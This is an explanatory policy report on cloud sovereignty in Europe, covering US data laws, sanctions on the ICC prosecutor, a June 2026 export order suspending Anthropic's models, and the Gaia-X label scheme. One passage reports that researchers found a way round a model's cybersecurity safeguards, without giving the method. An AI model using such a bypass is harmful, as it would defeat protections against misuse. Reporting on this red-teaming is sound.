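# What Europe's cloud sovereignty programmes teach governments that rely on foreign frontier AI models

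## Cloud services, AI models and dependence on a foreign supplier

Cloud sovereignty is a government's control over the computing it rents from others. European governments have pursued it since about 2011, mostly with American suppliers in mind, through subsidies, common standards, security certification, licensed technology and procurement rules. They now face a similar dependence in artificial intelligence, where the leading models are mostly American and can become unavailable at short notice. In June 2026, two models from the American developer Anthropic went offline worldwide because of a US government order. How much of the experience with clouds applies to AI models depends on what a government rents in each case and what the supplier can do once the government relies on it.

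### What a government rents

A cloud service lets a customer use computing over a network, on machines that the provider owns and runs. The industry sorts these services into layers. In infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing power and storage and installs its own programs on them. A tax authority, for example, might move its assessment software largely unchanged from its own machines to rented ones. In platform as a service, the provider also manages the operating system, the databases and the tools that the customer's programmers use to build software. Software as a service is a finished product, such as email, word processing or video meetings. The Dutch tax office uses Microsoft's cloud, Azure. *How the EU became a digital colony* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the EU institutions work almost exclusively on Microsoft Teams.

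How easily a customer can leave depends on which layer it buys. A customer that rents machines can take its programs and data elsewhere, but one that uses finished software can take only its data and has to find another program that can read them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, which produces a long list of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model.

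Most users never hold a copy of the model. They have API access, which means their software calls the model through an application programming interface. A ministry's software might, for example, send a letter over the network to be summarised. The model runs on the supplier's machines, and the supplier returns the summary and usually charges by the amount of text. An official who types a question into ChatGPT uses much the same arrangement through a web page. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also resell other developers' models this way, but the customer still holds nothing it could run on its own.

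The alternative is an open-weight model, which the user downloads and runs under a licence on machines it chooses. The ministry then needs chips, staff to operate them and a plan for installing newer versions. The French company Mistral, the EU's closest equivalent to a frontier developer, has done well with smaller open models that customers can adapt, though Schaefer places it behind its American and Chinese competitors.

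Public bodies in Europe already use foreign models. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has announced agreements with the UK Ministry of Justice and with Germany, both labelled "sovereign AI". When Anthropic's models went offline, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to one of them, Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports his statement in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, but does not say how many hospitals were affected or how they used the model. The statement is reasonable evidence that hospitals had begun to use it, but poor evidence of how much medical work depended on it.

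### Four powers over the customer

A supplier can stop the service, read the customer's data, change the price and terms, and change how the service behaves. The supplier's home government may hold the same powers indirectly, if its law allows it to give the supplier orders.

**Stopping the service.** A supplier can cut off its customers, but cloud customers have lost service mainly through accidents. When Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, failed in October 2025, digital services across Europe went offline, including systems that the European Commission used. A deliberate stop could last much longer, but customers can prepare for one. They own their programs, so if they keep a recent copy of their data elsewhere, they can start again on other machines.

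A ministry that uses a closed model cannot keep a copy of it, so if the supplier withdraws the model, the ministry has to switch to a different one. Switching may be technically easier than moving a large database, because both models take in text and return text. The new model will answer differently, though, so the ministry has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. The government that controls the first model may also control the obvious replacements. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations described to Schaefer a hypothetical escalation in which Washington restricts access to models together with chip exports and cloud capacity, and thought that Europe could do little about it at present. A ministry that runs open weights is much better placed, because the developer can withhold the next version but cannot switch off the ministry's copy.

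In the memorandum to its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission warns that the dominant cloud providers are subject to extraterritorial laws, which apply to what a company does or holds outside the country that passed them. Some of these laws oblige providers to hand over data. Customers can partly protect themselves by encrypting their files and keeping the key, so that the provider stores only scrambled text. This works for storage but mostly fails for computation, because ordinary software needs the data in readable form.

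Under normal API access, each request reaches the supplier's machines in readable form because the model has to compute on it. Over some months, these requests give a fair picture of what a ministry is drafting and what its officials are worried about. The supplier still receives only what the customer sends, whereas the host of a population register holds the whole register. This difference shrinks as officials let models search entire file systems.

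**Changing the price and terms.** A supplier has more power to change its price and terms when its customers are locked in, meaning that they would lose money, time and some functions by moving to another supplier. Cloud providers have deepened this lock-in with fees for taking data out, proprietary formats and long contracts. In one recent case, the American company Broadcom bought VMware, a leading maker of the software that many clouds use to divide one physical machine into many virtual ones, and users then reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%.

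Model suppliers can also raise prices, though customers can redirect requests to a competitor fairly easily, which should limit increases. Their terms restrict what customers do more than a storage provider's terms would. A usage policy, which sets out who may use a model and for what, can prohibit particular kinds of police or military work. The supplier also decides when to retire a version, and a ministry that has tested the old version and prefers it cannot keep it.

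A provider's power to change how its service behaves hardly matters for rented machines. If the provider altered a stored file, that would be a fault, and the customer could prove it by comparing the file with a copy. Finished software is less stable, because the provider adds and removes functions as it likes, but a spreadsheet still has to add up correctly.

A customer of an AI model is paying for its behaviour. Through training and standing instructions, the developer decides which values the model follows, what it refuses and which of two conflicting demands it puts first. The developer can revise these alignment choices without moving any of the customer's data. Developers do publish descriptions of the behaviour they intend, but these are too general to settle how a model should summarise a particular asylum file, so a ministry may struggle even to show that the behaviour has changed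 for the worse. Open weights let the ministry keep the behaviour fixed for as long as it wants, but that behaviour initially reflects the foreign developer's choices.

Cloud policy has prepared governments least for a supplier's power over a model's behaviour. The Commission's case for the Act rests on two risks from foreign cloud providers, access to data and interruption of service. The Commission comes close to addressing behaviour in a recital, an introductory paragraph that gives reasons for a law, where it argues that the EU must be able to develop and govern frontier AI if the technology is to fit "Union values". That argument supports having European models, but it gives a ministry no method for controlling a foreign model it already uses.

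### European providers' share of their home market

According to the Commission, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. Both numbers match those in *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), by the American market research firm Synergy Research Group. European providers' revenue at home more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Most of that growth went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together now hold 70% of the market. The European leaders, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

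John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, attributes the gap to scale. American providers invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for a challenger. OVHcloud, a French company and one of the larger European providers, made about €361 million in capital investments in its entire 2025 financial year. The range of services also matters, with Amazon offering around 200 and OVHcloud around 80. Most customers use only a few, and European companies generally cover the basic ones well, but buyers who want everything under one contract will tend to choose the provider that offers more.

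The 15% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. In *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), a brief commissioned by Amazon Web Services, Copenhagen Economics objects that Synergy discloses neither its data nor its method and appears to leave out finished software. Amazon has an interest in the subject, but the objection is fair. The same brief cites an estimate by the data company Statista of €146.8 billion for European cloud revenue in 2024, more than twice Synergy's total, so the result depends heavily on which services are counted. It is hard to guess whether counting more of them would raise or lower the European share, since SAP is strong in business software and Microsoft in office software. The starting point is also uncertain. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, puts the European share of the infrastructure market at 22% in 2017 and 15% in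 2024. Europe lost about a third of its share by those figures and about half by the Commission's, although the two series agree on the present level.

Later reports describe much the same situation. Copenhagen Economics still used the 15% figure in June 2026, and in November Euronews's *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) described the European alternatives as growing but still a fraction of the size of the three American companies. The Commission wants the European share to reach 30% by 2035. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission's own scenarios are 17% if things go well, 15% if nothing changes and 10% if the earlier decline resumes.

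None of these figures covers government use alone, but the Dutch Court of Audit examined 1,588 cloud services in central government and found that more than half came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The markets for cloud services and AI models are also merging. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the world's ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. A government that now buys its models and computing separately may end up buying both from the same company.

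### What governments mean by digital sovereignty

In November 2025 all EU member states signed the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). They defined digital sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions freely, while benefiting from foreign partnerships where possible, and they ruled out isolation and protectionism. Austria, which had initiated the text, spoke of decisions "without undue reliance on external actors", as quoted in the Council of the EU's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The word "undue" leaves room for almost any level of dependence, which may help explain why every government could sign. The declaration is also not legally binding, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025).

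If sovereignty means free choice, a government needs to be able to change suppliers. It can do this by using several suppliers, storing data in portable formats and signing contracts that a ministry can leave. The ministry may keep renting services from Microsoft as long as it could realistically stop.

EuroStack is a more ambitious plan to rebuild Europe's digital supply chain so that its core technologies can run independently of American companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe should cut its dependence on American technology services from 80% to 40% by 2030. Cristina Caffarra, who founded an industry group for the plan, thinks the quickest step is to make public bodies buy European. Supporters disagree about the goal. Some want to remove American technology from the whole chain, from chips to models, while others only want stronger European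 firms. Both groups would use subsidies and purchasing preferences. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe doubts the whole approach. He would rather see European firms make themselves indispensable to the American supply chain, so that a cut-off would hurt both sides.

Lawyers offer a third meaning of sovereignty. Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025), a critique of the Berlin text, defines it to include the ability to apply and enforce EU law against powerful companies from outside the Union. On this view, having regulators with enough staff and the courage to act matters more than who owns the data centre.

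Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, argue that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads them over several suppliers and partners, and insists on portability. This is close to the member states' idea of free choice, but adds a method. The two institutes behind the study, Brookings and CEPS, disclose donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which would do better under this policy than under EuroStack. The institutes state that donations did not influence the findings, and the argument about chips and minerals holds regardless of the donations.

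The disagreement causes practical problems for buyers. Four associations of business technology users (Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and VOICE) end their *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty* by asking France, Germany and the EU to agree on a shared definition.

A ministry might draft its correspondence with a closed American model. On the free-choice definition, it is sovereign if it has tested a second model and can switch to it. A strict supporter of EuroStack would tell it to use a European model even if that model is weaker. On the legal definition, it may keep the American model, provided that the supplier obeys EU law and a regulator can punish violations. If the US government ordered the supplier to cut off foreign users, the regulator's fines would be of little use, because the supplier would be obeying its own government. The second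 model would help only if it were beyond the reach of the same order, and the European model would help if it were good enough to draft the letters. If the supplier instead quietly changed how the model answers, the second model would be useful mainly for comparison, and a regulator with a right to demand an explanation might help the ministry more than a data centre would.

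## How a foreign government can reach or stop a service

The US government has three main ways to act on a service that a European ministry rents from an American company. It can make the company hand over the ministry's data, forbid it to serve a particular person or organisation, or forbid it to supply a particular technology to foreigners. In each case the legal duty falls on the company. The ministry sometimes never learns of the measure, and it has little say in any court that reviews it.

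A data centre in Europe protects buyers from American orders less than they often hope. American law binds a US parent company even when the servers it controls are in Frankfurt, so the company must obey an order about them much as it would if they were in Virginia.

### Orders to hand over data

Until 2018 it was unclear whether a US warrant covered data that an American company stored abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails from a data centre in Ireland, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 23 March 2018. According to the French news site ActuIA, the Act lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if the data are stored outside the United States. The legal test is whether the company possesses or controls the data.

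To get the contents of files or messages, an investigator needs a warrant from an American judge, which requires probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. The company that receives the warrant can comply or ask the court to narrow or cancel it, for instance because compliance would break European law. The court may then weigh the interests of the two countries, a principle called comity. If the company loses, it has to hand over the data or face penalties for contempt. It can normally tell the customer about the warrant, but a court can forbid this if disclosure might harm the investigation.

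Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, described these safeguards under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she said that Microsoft passes requests for content on to the customer and has promised in its contracts to contest them in court. However, investigators can often get account details, such as names and payment records, with a subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval.

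Intelligence agencies use a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify a category of intelligence to collect for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the certification in secret, along with the rules for choosing targets and handling the collected data, but the agencies choose the individual targets themselves. The government then sends the provider a directive to help and to keep that help secret, so the customer normally doesn't find out. The provider can challenge the directive before the same court.

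Under section 702, no judge approves the individual target. Brussels Signal (2025), in its account of a French Senate report on section 702 and the CLOUD Act, wrote that the US government needs only a judge's authorisation to obtain data. That roughly describes the CLOUD Act but makes section 702 sound stricter than it is. Section 702 also covers more than crime. It allows the collection of foreign intelligence, which includes information about foreign affairs, so a diplomat's drafts could be of interest even if nobody suspects an offence.

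It is hard to establish how often American authorities obtain European public data in these ways. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that it had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services said that no demand, including secret ones, had led his company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google said that American law does not let the company discuss FISA demands, so it publishes only ranges, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff know nothing more precise.

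The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, did not see how companies could publish exact counts of demands that they had to keep secret. He added that if the numbers were right, the laws would be useless, yet Congress was again debating FISA. His objection is a good one, but the testimony is still reasonable evidence that criminal investigators rarely take European public data from these companies. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence collection, because a manager in Paris may not know about a secret directive to the parent company.

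In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union examined section 702 in Schrems II, a case that began with a complaint about Facebook by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The court struck down the Privacy Shield, which had let companies send personal data from the EU to certified American firms. It found that section 702 and a related presidential order allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. The court let companies keep using standard contractual clauses, which are data protection terms approved by the European Commission. But whoever sends the data must check whether the receiving country's law allows the recipient to comply with the clauses, and must stop the transfer if it does not.

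Schrems II is about transfers of personal data. It did not ban American cloud providers, and it did not settle what happens when an American company keeps all the data in a European data centre but remains subject to American orders. In 2023 the EU and the United States replaced the Privacy Shield with a new arrangement, which Latombe challenged in his own name. He lost before the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed.

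How much a warrant can obtain from an AI supplier depends largely on how long the supplier keeps what its customers send. A supplier that deletes each request after answering it has little to hand over later. Anthropic, however, has required 30-day retention of customer data for its model Fable 5 so that it can detect and study misuse (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). This is a sensible reason, but a warrant could then reach all the drafts a ministry had sent to the model over the previous month.

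### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

The best-known statement about these laws comes from Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A Sénat committee investigating public procurement called him to appear on 10 June 2025 with Pierre Lagarde, the company's technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the senators asked about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body that serves schools and town halls. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, they asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement.

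Carniaux said that he could not guarantee it. ActuIA quotes him saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". The Senate's report, as quoted by Brussels Signal, concluded that "France is subject to US extraterritorial law". It also criticised the state for giving essential data infrastructure to American companies despite repeated warnings.

He was describing a legal duty and did not say that American agencies were reading French files. De Bilbao later testified that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public customer's data to a foreign authority. But Microsoft could not refuse a valid American order once it had lost its appeals.

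The 2026 inquiry had more trouble getting an answer. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over data once a judge had upheld the demand. De Bilbao talked about contesting demands and about technical limits, then offered a written reply. David called the question hypothetical. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google obeys the courts wherever it operates, whether the judge is German, Chilean, American or French. Chatelain thanked him for admitting it and took the other answers as a yes.

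If the customer alone holds the encryption key, Microsoft has nothing useful to hand over to a foreign government, but it is hard to protect requests to a closed AI model this way. De Bilbao also said that Microsoft could not reach data in a cloud with the French SecNumCloud qualification, which restricts foreign ownership and control.

Latombe also told the witnesses that Microsoft had dismissed an employee a few days after the employee gave sworn evidence to the Senate. De Bilbao took this to mean Carniaux and replied that Carniaux's departure had nothing to do with the hearing.

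### Sanctions and the prosecutor's mailbox

Sanctions don't require an order to any particular supplier. The US president issues an executive order, the government publishes the names of the people or organisations it covers, and every American person and company then has to stop dealing with them. No judge approves the list beforehand. The list is public, so those on it know they are sanctioned, but suppliers have to work out which of their services the ban covers.

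On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. By the end of the year the United States had also sanctioned eight judges and two deputy prosecutors. Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law scholar at the University of Reading, explains in the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* that Americans may not give them financial, material or technological services. The penalties include up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Faced with such penalties, company lawyers tend to stop legally doubtful services as well as forbidden ones, which is known as overcompliance. The Dutch government has been talking to the Court's suppliers to prevent this.

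In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft then confirmed to a Dutch website that a sanctioned official had lost access to its services, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*. But Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the Court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

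The two accounts are compatible, because cutting off one user does not end the contract with the organisation. Microsoft's written statement leaves out who disconnected Khan. Hugh Milward, a vice-president of Microsoft in the UK, told British MPs on 10 February 2026 that the decision was the Court's and not Microsoft's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But when Martin Wrigley MP suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, and that Khan was cut off as a result, Milward began his reply with "We did" before returning to the Court's control over its own users. The exchange is too muddled to establish who disconnected Khan, and the written statement is a safer guide to the company's position. The Court did not answer Justice Info's questions.

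It is well established that Khan lost his account because of an American sanction and that Microsoft took part in the discussions beforehand, but it is uncertain who switched the account off. This uncertainty matters less to a government assessing its own risk than one might conclude from the argument about it. Even if the Court switched off its own prosecutor's account, it presumably did so because it expected worse consequences if it refused.

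The wider damage to the Court is also disputed. Officials and lawyers told the Associated Press in May 2025 that the sanctions had halted the Court's work. According to Thorne's later assessment, the prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months, but investigations continued and American technology companies went on serving the Court. He thinks that sanctions on the whole institution would bring it to a halt. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Trump was considering such sanctions. The prosecutor's office uses American companies' services to store and analyse its evidence, and staff reportedly made backups in case Microsoft had to stop serving the Court. In October the Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

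Sanctions would affect AI models in much the same way. A supplier would have to close a sanctioned official's account, or a whole ministry's if the ministry itself were sanctioned. Sanctions would also bind every American supplier at once, so a second American model would be no use as a backup.

### Export controls and the order of June 2026

Export controls have long applied to weapons and sensitive machinery, and they also cover software and technical knowledge. Under US rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department decides which items need a licence and for whom. It can impose a requirement through a general rule or a letter to one company about one product, without a judge's approval. Congress has exempted these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge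 federal agencies in court.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The directive arrived three days later, on Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export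 controls on a particular frontier model.

The directive did not require a shutdown for Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both models were switched off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers could keep working with an older model if their software could change models and the older one was good enough. Greenberg Traurig thought the episode especially important for companies whose systems automatically adopt the newest model, and warned customers to check their own validation rules before switching.

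The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It complied but objected publicly, arguing that the same standard would stop almost every new model from any developer. After reviewing the Amazon report, it said several less capable models could produce the same results. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test.

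On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that his letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the foreign members of Project Glasswing.

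The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The public had been without the model for nearly nineteen days, though news reports described a two-week standoff. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through the others as quickly as possible.

Wingrove and Metz report that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Opus 4.8 then answers instead of Fable 5. European customers therefore got back a model that behaved somewhat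 differently than before, after negotiations in which they had no part.

Anthropic also made broader commitments to give the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to work on a voluntary industry standard too. Anthropic presented these steps partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation, so it is unclear how many the government demanded. In a post that Bove quotes, Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

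The government could also limit access to a model without a formal order. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Foreign customers can read about a formal order, but they may never learn that a private request delayed or restricted a model.

### The dispute over the “kill switch”

European critics of dependence on American technology often speak of a "kill switch", meaning Washington's ability to turn that technology off and, usually, its willingness to threaten to do so. Many of them saw the June order as proof. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks they misread it. In his view, the administration reacted hastily to an alleged security flaw and used export controls because it had no other tool. If it wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could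 find less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

The evidence about motive mostly supports him. The order covered two models that were three days old and none of Anthropic's other products. It applied to foreigners of every nationality, came with no known demand on any European government, and ended once Anthropic had changed the safeguards. A political motive is possible, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. But in that case the target was an American company, and Europeans were affected only incidentally.

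Reiners is less convincing when he says export controls were the only tool. The administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and OpenAI's restricted release shows that such requests sometimes worked.

The harm a cut-off would do to America is also a weaker deterrent than it looks. American customers lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, a problem suppliers can solve. Greenberg Traurig is already advising companies to map which of their users are foreign nationals and to review access controls. If Anthropic had such checks next time, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. The supplier would still lose its foreign revenue, which remains a real deterrent, but the administration would anger far fewer Americans.

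Milward made a similar argument about clouds to the British MPs, saying that technology is one of America's greatest exports, so cutting off a long-standing ally would make little sense. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland. Economic interest makes a deliberate cut-off unlikely, but Byrne had reason to doubt that it would always prevent one. Reiners concedes that Washington wants to keep the option of using its dominance when convenient, and that the EU has asked for guarantees of access but received none.

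Whatever the motive, the order shows that the US government can cut off every foreign user's access to a frontier model within hours, without a court hearing or any warning to customers. Anthropic strongly disagreed but complied the same day, so a supplier's goodwill offers little protection. The order did not exempt allies, and American organisations were the first to regain access. It does not show that the US government would cut off a whole country or stop a cloud service that hospitals and tax offices run on. Those steps would do far more damage and be much harder to pass off as a narrow security measure.

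For a ministry planning ahead, a shutdown prompted by a security scare is in one respect more worrying than one meant to coerce allies. Coercion would follow a dispute, which gives some warning, whereas a security scare can follow the release of any powerful new model, even when relations are good. Diplomatic assurances would also help less, because no government is likely to promise to keep a model online after deciding that the model is dangerous.

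## Gaia-X and the attempt to federate European providers

A ministry that can switch suppliers within days is much less vulnerable to a sudden order from the US government. Gaia-X was Europe's most ambitious attempt to give cloud customers that ability. The German economy ministry presented the project in October 2019, France joined, and in 2020 a Franco-German team set up an association to run it. Within about two years the association had more than 300 members, including large European users and the leading cloud providers from Europe, the United States and China.

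### One cloud from many providers

Francesco Bonfiglio, who became the association's chief executive in 2020, told the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that no single European company could match a hyperscaler's range, capacity and coverage, but that a federation of them could. Under the plan, the members would remain separate companies and follow common rules, so that customers could combine their services and replace any one of them.

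A hospital group, for example, might store its scans with a French company, analyse them on an Italian company's processors and keep a backup in Germany. Without common rules, its staff would have to study three sets of contracts and technical documents and write software to connect the services. Gaia-X's founders wanted every provider to describe its services in a standard format that computers can read, so that software could compare hundreds of offers. Each description would include the location of the data centres, the other services the provider relies on and how customers can get their data out. It would also carry a digital signature to identify who made the claims.

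Institut Mines-Télécom's *Gaia-X Builds Momentum with First Federated Cloud Services Catalogue* announced that the catalogue, an early result of Gaia-X, now let vendors of all sizes build services from compatible parts and "compete at the scale and scope demanded by customers". The French institute also promised a demonstration for local authorities that would run on the clouds of several competing European vendors.

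Gaia-X also had a second purpose, which gradually became the main one: supporting data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under agreed rules without first copying everything into a central database. In Catena-X, the data space for the car industry, a manufacturer can calculate a car's carbon footprint from figures that its suppliers hold, while each supplier decides who may see its figures and for what purpose. This solves a real problem for industry but does little to reduce dependence on American clouds, because a supplier can take part using a machine rented from Microsoft.

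### From self-description to label

A provider first has to prove its identity. Gaia-X (2026) explains the steps in its June magazine, using a free web tool that guides providers through them. The provider buys an electronic certificate from a recognised issuer and publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys in a small online file. It signs its statements with the other key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures against the published key. The provider then enters an official registration number, such as its VAT number. A Gaia-X service known as a notary checks the number and returns a signed confirmation. The provider adds signed statements of its name, the countries where it has offices and its acceptance of Gaia-X's terms, and sends everything to a digital clearing house.

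A clearing house is an organisation that runs Gaia-X's checking software. The software tests whether the signatures in the bundle are genuine and come from trusted issuers, and whether anything is missing. If the bundle passes, the clearing house issues a signed credential that any other participant's computer can verify.

So far the provider has shown only that it exists and has accepted the rules. For each cloud service it then submits a description with claims about contracts, data protection, security, portability and environmental impact. Under the rulebook that Gaia-X released in May 2026, the service can reach one of four grades:

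- Standard Compliance, the entry grade, rests on the provider's own signed declarations and automated checks.
- Level 1 adds data protection under EU law and the right to use a logo.
- Level 2 brings in an outside auditor, and the provider must offer to keep all customer data within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).
- Level 3 adds limits on foreign control.

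The automated checks are quick and cheap, but they show little about how a company behaves. A clearing house can use them to confirm that a recognised auditor issued a security certificate, but not to find out whether staff have ever tested the backup plan in a provider's declaration.

A service also cannot be graded higher than any other service it depends on. If a German company runs its payroll software on Amazon's machines, the software cannot reach Level 3, because Amazon cannot. This is one of the better ideas in the scheme, since a buyer looking only at the name on the contract would easily miss that the software runs on an American company's machines.

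The rules on switching are much weaker than the original vision. A provider must return customers' data in a structured and commonly used format and explain, before the contract begins, how leaving works, how long it takes and what it costs. It does not have to ensure that another provider can run the customer's programs. The hospital group would get its scans back but might still have to rewrite the software that analyses them.

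### What Level 3 demands

A Level 3 provider must have its headquarters in the European Economic Area and process and store all customer data there. Shareholders from elsewhere may not control it, directly or through intermediate companies. It may use foreign subcontractors, but they may not have access to customer data or manage who can log in. It must reject foreign authorities' requests for European customers' data unless they are valid under European law. It must also have "operating autonomy", meaning it can keep the service running with its own skills or adequate alternatives.

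These demands cover most of the dangers American law creates for cloud customers and would rule out Microsoft, whatever it promised about its European data centres. According to ITPro's *CIOs wrestle with Europe's new digital sovereignty approach*, the French electricity company EDF wants Level 3 for its nuclear programme's data space.

Gaia-X's standards of proof are less strict than its requirements. It makes outside certification compulsory only where it has recognised at least two standards that cover a requirement. Otherwise, the provider may declare its own compliance. The rulebook lists one recognised standard, the French SecNumCloud, for headquarters location and operating autonomy, and none for foreign shareholders and subcontractors. Read literally, the rules therefore let a provider earn the highest label partly through its own declarations about who controls it.

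This may not matter much for headquarters and shareholders, because anyone can look them up in company registers and a false claim would be risky. Operating autonomy is much harder to judge from outside. A provider may sincerely believe it could carry on if an American software company stopped sending it updates, and discover only in a crisis that it cannot. A buyer worried about a cut-off should ask for evidence of operating autonomy even when the service has the label.

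CISPE, a trade association of cloud infrastructure providers, is also involved in nearly every stage of the process. It is a founding member of Gaia-X, has a seat on its board and chairs the committee responsible for the rules. Several of CISPE's codes count as recognised standards. It also acts as a clearing house and runs the catalogue of labelled services. Industry bodies often write technical standards, and there is no evidence that CISPE gave anyone an undeserved label. But because sellers help set the rules for these labels and issue them, a government that wanted to rely on the labels for sensitive work would do well to have someone else check them.

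### What Gaia-X promised and delivered

The association produced specifications fairly steadily, but services took much longer. In March 2021, Autolitano and Pawlowska wrote in *Europe's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* that it was too early to judge the project, though they already saw challenges. According to Forrester's *Gaia-X Is Back, But Only Adoption Will Signal Success*, many people had written Gaia-X off by late 2022, when its service catalogue was empty and its membership had stopped growing. That December, Bonfiglio announced the first clearing house and showed more than 170 service descriptions that were ready for checking. CISPE says that it and its members presented "hundreds of compliant services" at the 2022 and 2023 summits. The two accounts may describe much the same list, since CISPE could have counted descriptions that were ready for checking as compliant services.

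In July 2025, CISPE (2025) promised up to 3,000 labelled services by November. To enter, a provider only had to declare at least one service that met at least one of seven standards, and it could assess the service itself.

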